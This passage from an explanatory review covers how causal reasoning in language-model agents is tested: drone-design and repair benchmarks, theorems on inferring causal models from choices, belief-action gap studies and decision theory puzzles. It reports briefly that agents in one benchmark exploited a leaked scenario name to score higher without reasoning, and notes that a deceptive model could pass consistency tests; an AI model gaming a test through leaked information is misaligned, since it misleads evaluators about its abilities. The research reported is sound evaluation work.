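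In seven more scenarios, the hidden factor is electromagnetic interference. Drones that fly low are lost more often, but only because the low zones have more interference, so giving them stronger engines to fly higher doesn't help. The conference page for *CausalGame* compares this to early evidence that altitude protected people from cholera, when the real cause was contaminated water lower down. The probability that a mission fails is 1.5(e − 0.1), where e is the interference level, or zero if that is negative. At e = 0.6, 75% of missions would fail. The best combination of shield and signal filter removes 92.5% of the interference, which reduces e from 0.6 to 0.045 and the failure rate to zero.

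Of the 30 models, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average survival rate when using tools over several turns, at 68.0%. The best possible designs would achieve between 78% and 85%, depending on the scenario. Submitting the starting design unchanged achieved 49.0%, and a random design achieved 52.0%. Larger reasoning budgets didn't consistently help. For example, GPT-5.5 averaged 66.8% at its ordinary setting and 65.4% at its highest.

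Opus 4.5's scores varied widely between scenarios. It averaged 79.0% in the six antenna scenarios, which is above the winning threshold. Its lowest scores, 31.2% and 27.3%, were in two scenarios where conditions change between the tests and the final mission. In one of these, storms hit 70% of test flights but only 30% of final ones, so the best design in the tests is not the best for the final mission. An agent that didn't know about the change could reason correctly about its experiments and still submit the wrong design. Without these two scenarios, Opus 4.5 averaged 74.4%.

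Comparing the basic antenna and interference scenarios with versions that have no selection bias gives a better measure of how much misleading records matter. The average survival rate across all models was 63.8% with the bias and 72.5% without it. The biased records led the agents to worse designs even though they could run their own tests in both versions.

### Good results with poor explanations

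Language models graded each run on whether the agent had identified the mechanism, avoided the trap and explained the causal chain. Only 5 to 7% of sessions received credit for causal reasoning. The share depends on what is counted, because the paper also places 24.1% of the tool-using sessions in a group that shows some causal reasoning, most of it weak. The graders agreed only moderately on these criteria. According to *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?*, an article from MBZUAI, the university where several of the researchers work, even the five models with the best overall grades scored near the bottom on causal reasoning and near the top on experimental design and use of data.

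An agent can find a good design without understanding why it works. For example, it may try several armour values for the antenna, keep the one with the most survivors, and arrive at zero that way. In the interference scenarios, only two runs came close to the best possible result, and neither earned any credit for causal reasoning. In the antenna scenarios, designs with higher survival did tend to come with better explanations. The average score on one of the three causal criteria rose from 0.05 among the worst designs to 0.42 among the best.

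An agent may also understand the mechanism but leave it out of its report, particularly since the instructions define victory by the survival rate alone. A missing explanation is therefore weaker evidence of misunderstanding than a wrong one. Chen, Chen and colleagues checked this by looking at the designs. In 9.7% of 504 antenna sessions, the agent tested a design with antenna armour of 5 or less, which is close to the best value, but submitted one with 10 or more. In one session, Opus 4.5 did this after 70% of the drones with the lighter armour had survived.

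Noise makes such mistakes more likely for an agent that can't explain why a design works. If an agent splits its 200 drones into ten batches of 20, the observed survival rate of a design with a true rate of 80% will vary with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. One unlucky batch could lead the agent to abandon a good design. An agent that knew why a broken antenna helps would have a reason to test the design again.

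One result suggests that understanding has practical value. Among runs whose test designs had survival rates of 75 to 85%, those with full credit for causal reasoning did 3.0 percentage points better in the final mission than in testing, while the others did 4.5 points worse. Part of this difference may come from the scenarios, because runs in the interference scenarios earned almost no credit, and conditions in one of those scenarios changed before the final mission.

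Agents also found a way to achieve high survival without causal reasoning. In early runs, the game's software exposed the name of the hidden scenario, and one agent inferred from the words "env shift" that conditions would change. The 13 affected models repeated the name in their final reports in 20% to 62% of trials. Survival in those trials averaged 18.5 points higher than with the name removed. The researchers closed the leak before collecting their main results, but it shows that scoring an action by its outcome works only if experiments are the agent's sole source of information about the system.

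### When does an explicit causal model help?

If agents have difficulty building a causal model, a developer could supply one. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027), a paper for a conference to be held in May 2027, studies agents that coordinate several components, such as a shop's payment and delivery services. An agent that has seen many payment updates followed by shipments could learn this sequence perfectly and still be wrong about what happens when the agent itself changes a payment.

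They prove that more observational data can't remove this error when a hidden factor affects both the recorded actions and their results. The expected squared error of a prediction is at least the squared difference between that prediction and the true average after the intervention. In the server log without its severity column, the predicted recovery rate after a restart is 0.54, but the true rate is 0.70. This difference adds 0.16² = 0.0256 to the expected squared error, however many rows the log has.

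The error then spreads to other components. In a linear system, each path to another component multiplies the error by the strengths of the arrows along it, and the results for all the paths add up. If the recovery rate affects a server's workload along a single path of strength 2, the error of 0.16 becomes 0.32. A second path of strength −2 would cancel it. A causal model therefore helps most when there is confounding and the affected component strongly influences the outcome that matters. Without confounding, a model of the observations would predict just as well.

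Song and Cai's system, CausalCompose, records what each component does and how the others respond. It adds an arrow between two components when the evidence supports one, then follows the arrows to predict the results of an action. If q is the chance that a useful intervention occurs at each opportunity and r the chance of detecting the response, the system finds all E true arrows with probability at least 1 − δ after

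N ≥ ln(E/δ) / (qr)

opportunities per arrow. With ten arrows, δ = 0.05, q = 0.5 and r = 0.8, this comes to 14.

The guarantee covers missing arrows but not false ones. The rule in the proof keeps an arrow after a single match between an action and a response. If each opportunity had a 5% chance of producing a match by coincidence, 14 opportunities would give about a 50% chance of a false arrow. CausalCompose also checks whether the direction and delay of a response are consistent, which should remove some of these errors. Another weakness is that it treats the agent's own actions as interventions. If the agent mostly changes payments on orders that are already late, its records will be confounded in the same way as the engineers' log.

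Song and Cai report that causal structure improved planning across their tests, most clearly in tasks with structured tools, where dependencies determine which actions are valid and what they lead to. In dialogue and stories, causal knowledge helped when the agent received it in a form it could use when making a decision. Presentation also mattered for the graphs that GPT-4o extracted from stories.

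These gains don't necessarily mean that the agent reasons better about causes, because CausalCompose can also check an action's prerequisites and block it if they aren't met. For example, a shop could prevent many mistakes with a fixed rule that no order ships before payment clears, even if the agent didn't understand the reason for the rule.

### Faults in cloud systems

Diagnosing faults in cloud systems is a practical task similar to the server example. OpenRCA, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether language models can locate the root cause of a software failure from telemetry, the measurements a running system records. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) analyse why agents fail at this task in *Why do AI agents systematically fail at cloud root cause analysis?* Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues point out that the repair task in ACED goes further, because agents also change the system and the score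 depends on whether the repair works.

The difference matters because telemetry is observational. Suppose a slow database delays both the search page and the checkout page of a shop. The two delays will correlate closely, but restarting the search service won't speed up the checkout. An agent that knows both pages depend on the database can work this out from the telemetry, but an agent that has only learned that databases are often to blame would give the same answer. A matched pair of systems with the same measurements but different dependencies would distinguish the two agents.

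An agent can also name the right component and still choose the wrong fix. It might restart the database, give it more memory or undo a recent update, and only one of these may work. An ACED-style test would catch the wrong choice, but ACED assigns the controls' roles at random, whereas engineers usually know which services depend on which. Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues suggest adding worlds in which such knowledge narrows the search without giving away the answer.

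## When does behaviour justify attributing a causal model to an agent?

In ACED, a short program without a causal graph repaired about as many systems as GPT-6 Astra, so good choices in one kind of task aren't enough to justify attributing a causal model to an agent. Several theorems describe behaviour that would be enough, but they support two different claims. The first is that the agent's choices are consistent enough to describe with a causal model, though that model may be false. The second is that the agent chooses so well in so many circumstances that an observer could work out the true causal structure from its choices.

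### Preferences that fit a causal model

Halpern and Piermont try to infer what an agent believes each action would cause, using only the agent's ranking of actions. Some actions set one or more variables, and others are conditional, such as "if the fault is a memory leak, restart the server; otherwise do nothing".

The central test compares an action with the same action plus one more intervention. If the agent is indifferent between do(Y = y) and do(Y = y, Z = z), it treats Y = y as bringing about Z = z, because intervening to set Z as well would add nothing. The test covers one complete state of the system at a time, so both actions are conditional on the system being in state a.

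Suppose a server is down because of either a memory leak or a broken disk. Having it up again is worth 1 to the agent, and a restart costs 0.1. Somebody could also set the server to "up" directly by swapping in a spare, at no cost to the agent. An agent that believes a restart cures memory leaks but not broken disks would value the actions like this:

| Action | Memory leak | Broken disk |
|---|---|---|
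| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Restart | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Restart, and set the server to "up" | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Restart, and set the server to "down" | −0.1 | −0.1 |

When the fault is a memory leak, the agent is indifferent between restarting and restarting plus "up". When the fault is a broken disk, it is indifferent between restarting and restarting plus "down". An investigator who sees only the ranking, without the numbers, can therefore fill in the agent's equation for the server, in which a restarted server is up if the fault was a memory leak and down if it was a broken disk.

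Halpern and Piermont prove that a ranking fits some causal model if it satisfies five axioms:

- Suppose two lists of actions prescribe the same interventions equally often in every state. The agent must not rank every action on one list at least as high as its partner on the other, and one of them strictly higher.
- Once the outside influences are fixed, the agent treats only one state of the system as possible before it acts. It may be unsure which fault has occurred, but not how the system works.
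- After any intervention, every other variable has at least one value that passes the indifference test.
- Setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing else.
- Influences never run in a circle. If restarts affect the server, the server's state doesn't affect restarts.

The causal model is unique if exactly one value passes the indifference test each time, but this condition easily fails. Suppose the server has a status lamp that affects nothing and that the agent doesn't care about. The agent is then indifferent between a restart with the lamp on and a restart with it off, so we can't tell from its ranking whether it believes restarts switch the lamp on.

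Halpern and Piermont present the axioms as both necessary and sufficient, but an agent that acts on a causal model can violate the last one. Suppose the agent believes that a restart frees memory and that free memory brings the server up, but it cares only about the server. While the server is down, the agent has a reason to free the memory by hand. Once somebody has swapped in a spare, it no longer cares whether the memory is free. Under the paper's definition, this change in preference counts as the server's state affecting the memory. Since the memory also affects the server, the influences run in a circle, which violates the axiom. Yet a model with arrows from restart to memory to server describes this agent correctly. A violation of the axioms therefore isn't a reason to deny that an agent has a causal model, although satisfying them is a reason to attribute one.

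A complete test would also be very long. An action can set a yes-or-no variable to yes, set it to no or leave it alone, so ten such variables allow 59,049 interventions, not counting conditional actions. A tester also can't tell from a single choice that an agent is indifferent, because the agent has to pick something. The tester could get round this by attaching a small penalty to the extra intervention, which an agent should then avoid if it thinks the intervention adds nothing. The theorem covers only single decisions, whereas an agent that repairs a server makes a series of them.

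Even a complete ranking wouldn't show that the agent is right about the world. For example, a correlation-follower's preference for leaving servers alone fits a causal model that lacks the confounder. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make a similar objection to such representation theorems. One may be able to fit a model of the world to an agent that acts at random, even though doing so requires no knowledge of the world on the agent's part.

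### Good choices after many changes

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, avoid this objection by comparing the agent's choices with the best available ones. The agent is told how its environment has changed and must choose well without further training. Each change sets, shifts or flips a variable regardless of the other variables, and may be chosen at random from several.

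If the agent chooses optimally after every such change, somebody who knows its choices and goal can work out the true causal graph and its probabilities. If the agent's regret always stays below a small δ, the recovered probabilities are slightly wrong, with an error proportional to δ, and the recovered graph may lack weak arrows.

The proof involves finding the point at which the agent switches choices. Suppose an agent has to decide whether to warn customers that a shop's checkout page is slow. It can't see the page, and it scores 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. A slow database slows both the checkout page and the search page, but neither page affects the other. In the shop's records, the checkout page is slow 60% of the time overall and 80% of the time when the search page is slow.

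The investigator tells the agent that, with probability q, somebody has slowed the search page by hand, and that otherwise somebody has made the checkout fast. Let p be the probability that the checkout is slow after somebody slows the search page. The checkout is then slow with probability qp, so the agent should issue a warning when qp is above one half. An agent that acts on this rule switches at

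q* = 1/(2p), which gives p = 1/(2q*).

Slowing the search page has no effect on the checkout, so the correct p is 0.6 and the best agent starts issuing warnings at q = 0.83. An agent that relies on the correlation uses 0.8 and starts at q = 0.625. The investigator can vary q to find out which probability the agent acts on, without asking it anything. The investigator then repeats the procedure with the search page made fast. If p is the same both times, the search page doesn't affect the checkout.

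The general proof does this for every variable, starting with those that directly affect the score and working back through their causes. To find each variable's direct causes, it changes one other variable at a time while holding the rest fixed. Richens and Everitt also ran the procedure on simulated agents in 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables, to measure how errors in the recovered model depend on regret.

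### What the theorem assumes

The investigator must know the agent's goal and which variables exist, and the variables must include every common cause. In the example, the agent would also have to cope with changes to the database. The best choice must depend on the state of the environment, since otherwise the same choice would always be best. The result has rare exceptions, for example when one variable changes the spread of another but not its average.

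The most important restriction for tests of acting agents is that the decision must not affect anything in the environment that determines the score. A warning meets this condition because it doesn't change the checkout page, but restarting a server doesn't if recovery is one of the variables in the environment. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to such decisions, because the restriction mainly simplifies the proof. As it stands, the investigator has to know in advance how the decision and the environment together produce the score. Investigators can therefore use the theorem to find out what an agent has learned about how a database affects a web page, but not what it has learned about how its own restarts affect a server.

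The agent must also choose well without trying things out in the changed environment. In ACED, the agent can get the information it needs for a good repair by experimenting on the new system.

Richens and Everitt describe the agent as having learned a causal model, in the sense that its policy contains the same information as one. An enormous table listing the best choice for every possible change would satisfy their theorem. Anyone with the table could work out the causal graph, but looking up an entry requires no reasoning about causes. A language-model agent is unlikely to contain a full table because there are far too many changes to list. But a tester who tries only a few dozen changes can't rule out a small table or a few simple rules.

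### What follows when regret is high

An investigator can infer little about an agent's causal model from a loose limit on its regret. In the checkout example, a wrong decision has a regret of |2qp − 1|, so an agent allowed a regret of up to δ can choose either way whenever |2qp − 1| ≤ δ. The correct p is 0.6. If δ is 0.05, the investigator could recover any value between about 0.57 and 0.63. If δ is 0.2, the range is 0.5 to 0.75. The correlation-follower's regret in this set of choices reaches 0.25, just after it starts to issue warnings, so a limit of 0.3 would be too loose to rule out that an agent is following the correlation. Richens and Everitt point out that even a completely random policy satisfies a loose enough limit.

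An agent with high regret may still have a causal model, because the theorem shows only that low regret implies one. Richens and Everitt also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to work out low-regret choices, so an agent with high regret must either lack an accurate model or fail to make full use of one. For example, it might know that the search page doesn't affect the checkout and still multiply q by p incorrectly. Richens and colleagues note that, for their own theorem too, planning errors can hide what an agent has learned. In such cases, examining a network's internal activations might uncover a model that can't be inferred from its choices.

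The investigator may also be wrong about the agent's goal. If the agent treats a false alarm as much worse than a missed warning, it will start issuing warnings later than expected, and an investigator who assumes both errors are equally bad will underestimate p.

An agent's pattern of choices can be informative even when its regret is high. An agent that always switches at q = 0.625 acts as though p were 0.8, whereas an agent that chooses at random has no stable switching point. Reporting only their average regret would hide this difference.

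### Many goals in one environment

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goal instead. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. A goal is a series of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such series. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine the probability P of moving from one state to another after a given action, with an error of at most

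√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method is to offer the agent two mutually exclusive goals and observe which one it pursues. For example, one goal could be that at most k of the next 50 restarts succeed, and the other that more than k do. A good agent pursues whichever goal is more likely to be achieved, so the value of k at which it switches goals gives an estimate of how often restarts succeed.

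In the server example, severe cases recover with probability 0.5 after a restart and 0.3 without one. If δ is 0.1 and n is 51, the bound allows errors of up to 0.105 and 0.097 in the estimates of these probabilities, which together could just hide the difference of 0.2. With n = 501, the maximum errors fall to about 0.033 and 0.031. To guarantee that an agent's choices reveal even a moderate effect, the agent has to succeed at goals with dozens of steps or more.

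Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal even though its choices provide no information about these probabilities. A single decision about one server is similarly limited, since it shows at most which option the agent rates higher, not what probability it assigns to either.

The method still worked in experiments on agents that broke its assumptions. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee was useless. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and their errors shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

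These probabilities describe what the agent's actions do, but they don't always determine how variables affect one another at the same moment. Suppose an agent controls the valves of a pressure chamber and sees the air pressure and a barometer's needle together. It can learn how both respond to every valve without learning whether the pressure moves the needle or the needle moves the pressure, because almost any set of transition probabilities is compatible with either direction. If the agent can't push the needle itself, it can achieve every goal without knowing the direction. But if a technician bends the needle, an agent that thinks the needle moves the pressure will misjudge the pressure.

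Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. An agent could therefore complete every task in a benchmark and still fail when somebody interferes with a variable the agent never controlled. They also caution that their theorem shows only that a policy contains a model of the environment, not that the agent uses that model to plan.

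### Predicting choices that nobody has tested

Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent has a causal model and study how well its past behaviour predicts its choices under a new intervention. In the simplest case, the agent always chooses what its subjective causal model predicts will be best. The model is also grounded in this case, meaning it is correct about the effects of every decision in the environment where the observer has watched the agent.

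In one example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for each patient. Blood pressure is in a certain range (Z = 1) for 40% of patients. All of those patients do well under treatment 1, and half of them do well under treatment 0. A second drug will now put every patient's blood pressure in that range.

The AI may not choose treatment 1, because nobody has seen how the other 60% of patients would respond with their blood pressure in that range. The AI might believe that all of them would do well under treatment 0 and none under treatment 1. It would then expect 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 of all patients to do well under treatment 0 and 0.4 under treatment 1. If it believed the reverse, it would expect 0.2 under treatment 0 and 1.0 under treatment 1. The advantage it expects treatment 1 to have could therefore be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8.

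Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that agree on every past observation. Treatment 1 is better by 0.6 under one model, and treatment 0 is better by 0.4 under the other. An AI with either model would have behaved the same way so far, so an observer can't tell which treatment it will choose.

A prediction becomes possible when the new condition is already common. Let s be the share of patients with Z = 1, and keep the results within that group the same. The smallest possible advantage of treatment 1 is then

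s − (s/2 + 1 − s) = 1.5s − 1,

which is positive when s is above two thirds. Observations from several environments also narrow the range. If the observer allows for small errors in the AI's model, the range widens. If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision.

Even in familiar conditions, behaviour doesn't fully reveal some of an agent's beliefs, because they concern counterfactuals. Bellot and colleagues consider whether an AI believes that a person would have fared equally well as a member of a different group, which is one definition of fairness. Any observed behaviour is compatible with the AI believing its decisions are fair in this sense. Behaviour limits how much harm the AI could believe a decision causes compared with a default decision, but doesn't determine the amount.

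Attributing a causal model to an agent doesn't make its behaviour predictable in every situation. Suppose an agent restarts servers correctly under all the usual loads. If the owners plan to double the load on every server, they need to test the agent under the doubled load, unless most of the servers have already run under similar conditions.

### Testing for one intended effect

Attributing a single intention to an agent requires much less than attributing a whole causal model. In the diagrams that Ward and colleagues use, the agent's decision must be able to influence the outcome, and the outcome must be able to influence the agent's utility. Their definition compares the agent's action with an alternative that somebody has guaranteed would produce the same outcome, as in the example of Bob's garage and the insurance money. One version of the definition depends on the agent's own causal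 model, and another depends only on how the agent's behaviour changes after interventions in the environment.

The behavioural version suggests a test for the server agent. Suppose the agent decides to restart a server, and the tester then guarantees that the server will recover without a restart. If the agent chose the restart to make the server recover, it should now decide against restarting. If it just has a habit of restarting faulty servers, it will restart this one anyway. As with Alice's car, guaranteeing a side effect of the restart, such as users being logged out, shouldn't stop the agent from restarting the server.

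An agent may have several reasons for one action. Suppose an agent values a recovery at 0.2 and an installed update at 0.1. A restart achieves both, but the restart itself subtracts 0.05. If the tester guarantees one outcome whether or not the agent restarts, the other still makes a restart worthwhile, so the agent stops restarting only when the tester guarantees both. Ward and colleagues therefore count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a smallest set of outcomes whose guarantee would make the alternative at least as good. Testing one outcome at a time would wrongly suggest that this agent intended neither.

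They also limit intention to cases in which the action made a difference. Under the equations for the server example, three in five of the severe cases that recover after a restart would have recovered anyway, so on this definition the agent intentionally caused the recovery only in the other two in five.

The definition also covers the steps towards a goal. A robot fetching coffee intends to get the beans and to operate the machine, because it could skip either step if somebody guaranteed that step's result. By guaranteeing the result of one step at a time, a tester could trace the part of a causal model that an agent acts on without recovering the rest.

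The behavioural and subjective versions agree if the agent is robustly optimal and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. They can differ when the agent has false beliefs. In one example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In a causal model of the true facts, the accident achieves his aim. In his own model, the pedestrian and his uncle are different people, so he didn't intend it.

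In 2024, Ward and colleagues used their behavioural definition to infer the intentions of reinforcement-learning agents and language models, none of which were among the leading models of 2026. With a language model, the tester usually has to state the guarantee in the prompt, and the model may respond to the wording alone. A control would use the same words to guarantee that a different server will recover. An agent that also stops in this case is reacting to the wording and not to what the guarantee implies for its own server.

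An agent could still pass by following a rule learned from text, such as leaving alone anything that will fix itself. The tester could check for this by guaranteeing an earlier step in the causal chain instead of recovery itself. If a restart helps only by freeing memory, an agent that acts on that chain should also stop restarting when it learns that the memory will be freed anyway, even if nobody mentions recovery.

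## What do failures show about the causal models of language-model agents?

Suppose an agent reads version A of the server log, where the engineers looked only at severity when choosing which servers to restart, and decides never to restart a server. It has picked the action with the better average in the log, so only 50% of servers will recover instead of 70%. The agent may have no causal model of the servers, but at least five other explanations fit the same choice, and each leads to a prediction that a tester could check.

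| Explanation | What a tester should find |
|---|---|
| The agent has no causal model | It treats every correlation as though influence ran both ways |
| It has a wrong causal model | Its answers and choices consistently fit a different causal graph |
| It has the right model but doesn't use it to choose | It predicts recovery rates of 0.70 and 0.50, but still leaves the servers alone |
| It has the right model but treats its own choice as a sign of how bad the faults are | It restarts servers once it knows how severe each fault is |
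| It has the right model but gets lost in the data | It chooses correctly once somebody does the counting for it |
| Its model changes with the wording | Its predictions and its choice change together when the tester rephrases the description |

These explanations can overlap, and an agent may fail for different reasons on different tasks.

### No causal model, or a wrong one?

Suppose one agent only follows correlations. Another has misread the description and thinks that the engineers tossed a coin and that restarts affect severity, as in version B. Both use the plain averages, so neither restarts the servers, but they disagree about interventions. A tester could ask them how many faults would be severe if somebody made the engineers restart every server, and how many servers the engineers would restart if somebody made every fault mild.

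| | No causal model | Wrong model (restarts affect severity) | Right model (severity affects restarts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe faults after restarting every server | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Servers restarted after making every fault mild | 10% | 50% | 10% |

In the log, 90% of the restarted servers had severe faults, and the engineers restarted 10% of the servers with mild faults. An agent with no causal model repeats both figures when asked how likely a fault is to be severe if a restart is forced, and how likely a restart is if the fault is made mild. An agent with a causal graph, right or wrong, repeats only one of them, because in its graph either severity affects restarts or restarts affect severity, but not both.

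The leading language models seem to have at least some causal model. In ACED, they often moved a lever in the opposite direction from the one its correlation with the outcome suggested, and even GPT-4 usually identified which causal relations survive an intervention in a small graph. Some of Xun's small networks come closer to having no causal model, because they followed the correlation even when their prompts contained records from interventions.

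A wrong causal model should produce regular mistakes. For example, many language models, like adults, tend to assume OR rules in the blicket games. A wrong causal model can also fit all the evidence so far, as when DeepSeek-R1 named one blicket instead of two after experiments that couldn't reveal the second. It could have corrected that answer with another experiment, but not by reasoning better from the same results.

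### Does the agent act on what it believes?

An agent might predict the right recovery rates and still leave the servers alone. To show this, a tester must measure the agent's beliefs separately from its actions. That is difficult with a language model because any belief it states is also generated text. Three studies from 2026 compare beliefs with choices, although the beliefs mostly concern facts rather than causes.

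Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied 3,194 moves by gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, in a grid with walls, a key and a locked door. They trained classifiers to estimate, from the model's internal activations, which cell it took itself to be in. They also inferred from its moves how much it valued each cell. The belief-action gap is then

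R = max_a E[V(a)] − E[V(chosen action)],

where V(a) is the inferred value of the cell that action a leads to, and both averages use the estimated belief. It is like regret, except that it uses the agent's estimated beliefs and values in place of the true ones.

The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned in writing. The classifiers identified its exact cell in 34.8% of cases when it moved immediately, but in only 13.1% after it had reasoned. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can bring actions into line with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

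But a vaguer belief can shrink the gap by itself. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be in either of two cells, and moving left is best in one while moving right is equally good in the other. Neither move is better on average, so the gap is zero whichever the agent chooses. The inferred values are also rough. They predicted 29.2% of moves correctly before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves.

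The model's own reports are easier to interpret. In three cases, it correctly reported a wall in the direction it had chosen, then walked into it anyway. These cases come closest to the server failure, because the model had correct information about what the action would do. The researchers also tracked which move the model preferred as it reasoned. Of 161 switches from a best move to a worse one, 66 happened while all six of its reports about its current situation were correct. Those 66 may still be planning errors, since an agent can locate itself correctly and still misjudge the route.

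In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed a test that doesn't require knowing what the agent values. They gave three models, one of them at two reasoning settings, 200 cases from each of four medical tasks. In one conversation the model stated the probability that a patient was ill, and in another it diagnosed the patient as ill or healthy, or declined to decide.

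If a model's stated probability of heart disease reflects everything it has gathered about a patient, then among patients given a 30% chance, those it diagnoses as ill should turn out to be ill no more often than the others. All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, so the models' choices contained information about the illness that their stated probabilities lacked. The discrepancy was fairly small for the stronger models. Adding the model's choice to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, compared with 15.2% for Llama 4 Scout.

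A second test checked whether higher stated probabilities went with choices that make more sense for sick patients. This pattern was clear in nine of the 16 combinations. Six others were compatible with it but inconclusive, and Llama 4 Scout's results on the fever task contradicted it.

A model can fail the first test without acting on an unstated belief. If it would answer 25%, 30% or 35% when asked the same question repeatedly, a single answer is a noisy measurement of its belief, and its choice will add information beyond that answer. Passing doesn't prove much either, because an agent that states random probabilities and acts at random passes the first test. Yamin, Tang and colleagues note that a sophisticated deceiver could pass both.

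Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, allow for noise from the start. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Each case came with 16 prompts, three asking how likely something was and 13 asking for a decision. They then tried to explain all 16 answers with one number z between 0 and 1, the degree of belief. For a decision that the model takes with probability P, they assumed that

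ln[P / (1 − P)] = α + β ln[z / (1 − z)],

where α and β are constants for each prompt and β is positive, so a stronger belief always makes the action more likely.

When the researchers estimated z from one kind of prompt and used it to predict the answers to the other kind, they ranked 80 to 95% of pairs of cases correctly for the most capable models, compared with 50% for guessing. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. The answers of weaker models were much less predictable.

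In single decisions about facts, the best models mostly act in line with what they say they believe. When a leading model fails a short task like the server log, it is therefore less likely that the model had the right belief but didn't act on it. That explanation remains plausible for small models and long tasks. In *CausalGame*, agents sometimes tested a nearly ideal antenna design and then submitted a worse one, although noisy results could also explain that.

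Smolin and Wilder's method could also test causal beliefs. The uncertain fact would be whether restarting servers raises their recovery rate, and researchers would use a model's answers about that effect to predict whether the model restarts them.

### When an action is a sign of its outcome

An agent can also choose an action because it would be good news, even when the agent knows the action is ineffective. Suppose half of all people carry a gene that causes heart attacks and also makes people wake late. Among carriers, 80% wake late, compared with 20% of other people. Heart attacks affect 30% of carriers and 10% of others, and waking late does not harm the heart. Therefore, 26% of late risers have a heart attack, compared with 14% of early risers. Someone who enjoys sleeping late might still set an alarm because waking early would suggest a lower risk, even though they know the alarm can't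 reduce that risk.

Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected utility given that one takes it, E[U | a]. A person who sets an alarm is more likely to be an early riser who lacks the gene, so the theory seems to favour setting the alarm. Causal decision theory uses E[U | do(a)] and recommends sleeping in, because the risk is 20% with or without the alarm. The two theories can share a causal model, and *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) proposes structural equation models as a common foundation for decision theory.

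Someone who sets the alarm therefore doesn't necessarily think that waking late causes heart attacks. Their choice after a genetic test would show whether they do. Once people know whether they carry the gene, getting up early gives them no more evidence about their risk, so someone following the evidential rule would also sleep in. Someone who believed that waking late harms the heart would still set the alarm.

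Supporters of evidential decision theory often argue that the genetic test is unnecessary. If the gene works by making people want to sleep late, anyone who notices this desire already has the evidence. Acting on the desire or resisting it gives no further evidence, so both theories recommend sleeping in. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence.

For the same reason, an evidential rule is a poor explanation of the server failure. The agent sets one rule for all future faults before it has seen any of them, so its decision can't be a sign of how severe they are. With the right causal model, causal and evidential decision theory both give an expected recovery rate of 0.70 if the agent restarts the servers. The agent would calculate 0.54 only if it treated its own decision as one of the engineers' decisions. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion, and it means the agent's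 model of its own situation is wrong.

The theories recommend different actions when an action is good evidence about something it can't affect. The standard case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. As *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes it, a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. The player can take both boxes or only the opaque one. An accurate predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

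Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. A player who takes only the opaque box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while one who takes both can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the contents are already fixed and taking both yields $1,000 more either way. A player who takes one box needn't believe that this choice puts money in it.

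### Which rule do language models follow?

Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues wrote a set of questions that test whether a model understands these theories separately from which one it prefers. The current version is DTBench, from the research organisation Redwood Research. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI benchmarks, it has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 that ask for a model's own view, such as whether to take one box. A model that guessed would get 40% of the first group right.

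Ignorance of the theories is no longer a serious obstacle. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the 407 questions correctly. When such a model recommends one box, it probably understands what the choice can affect.

More capable models also tend to favour evidential answers. Oesterheld and colleagues first found this pattern, and *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) quotes the same finding from Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. But the questions mostly concern predictors and copies, and very few resemble the gene case, as the people who built the question set explain in comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of that model's documentation. They add that on nearly all the questions, evidential decision theory agrees with functional decision theory, which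 counts a correlation only if it runs through the agent's own way of deciding.

An informal test from early 2026, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, covered both kinds of case. All seven models took one box in Newcomb's problem. In the Smoking Lesion, a version of the gene problem in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, all six models that answered chose to smoke. An agent that followed every correlation would have taken one box and not smoked. The models' answers fit both functional decision theory and evidential decision theory with the tickle defence.

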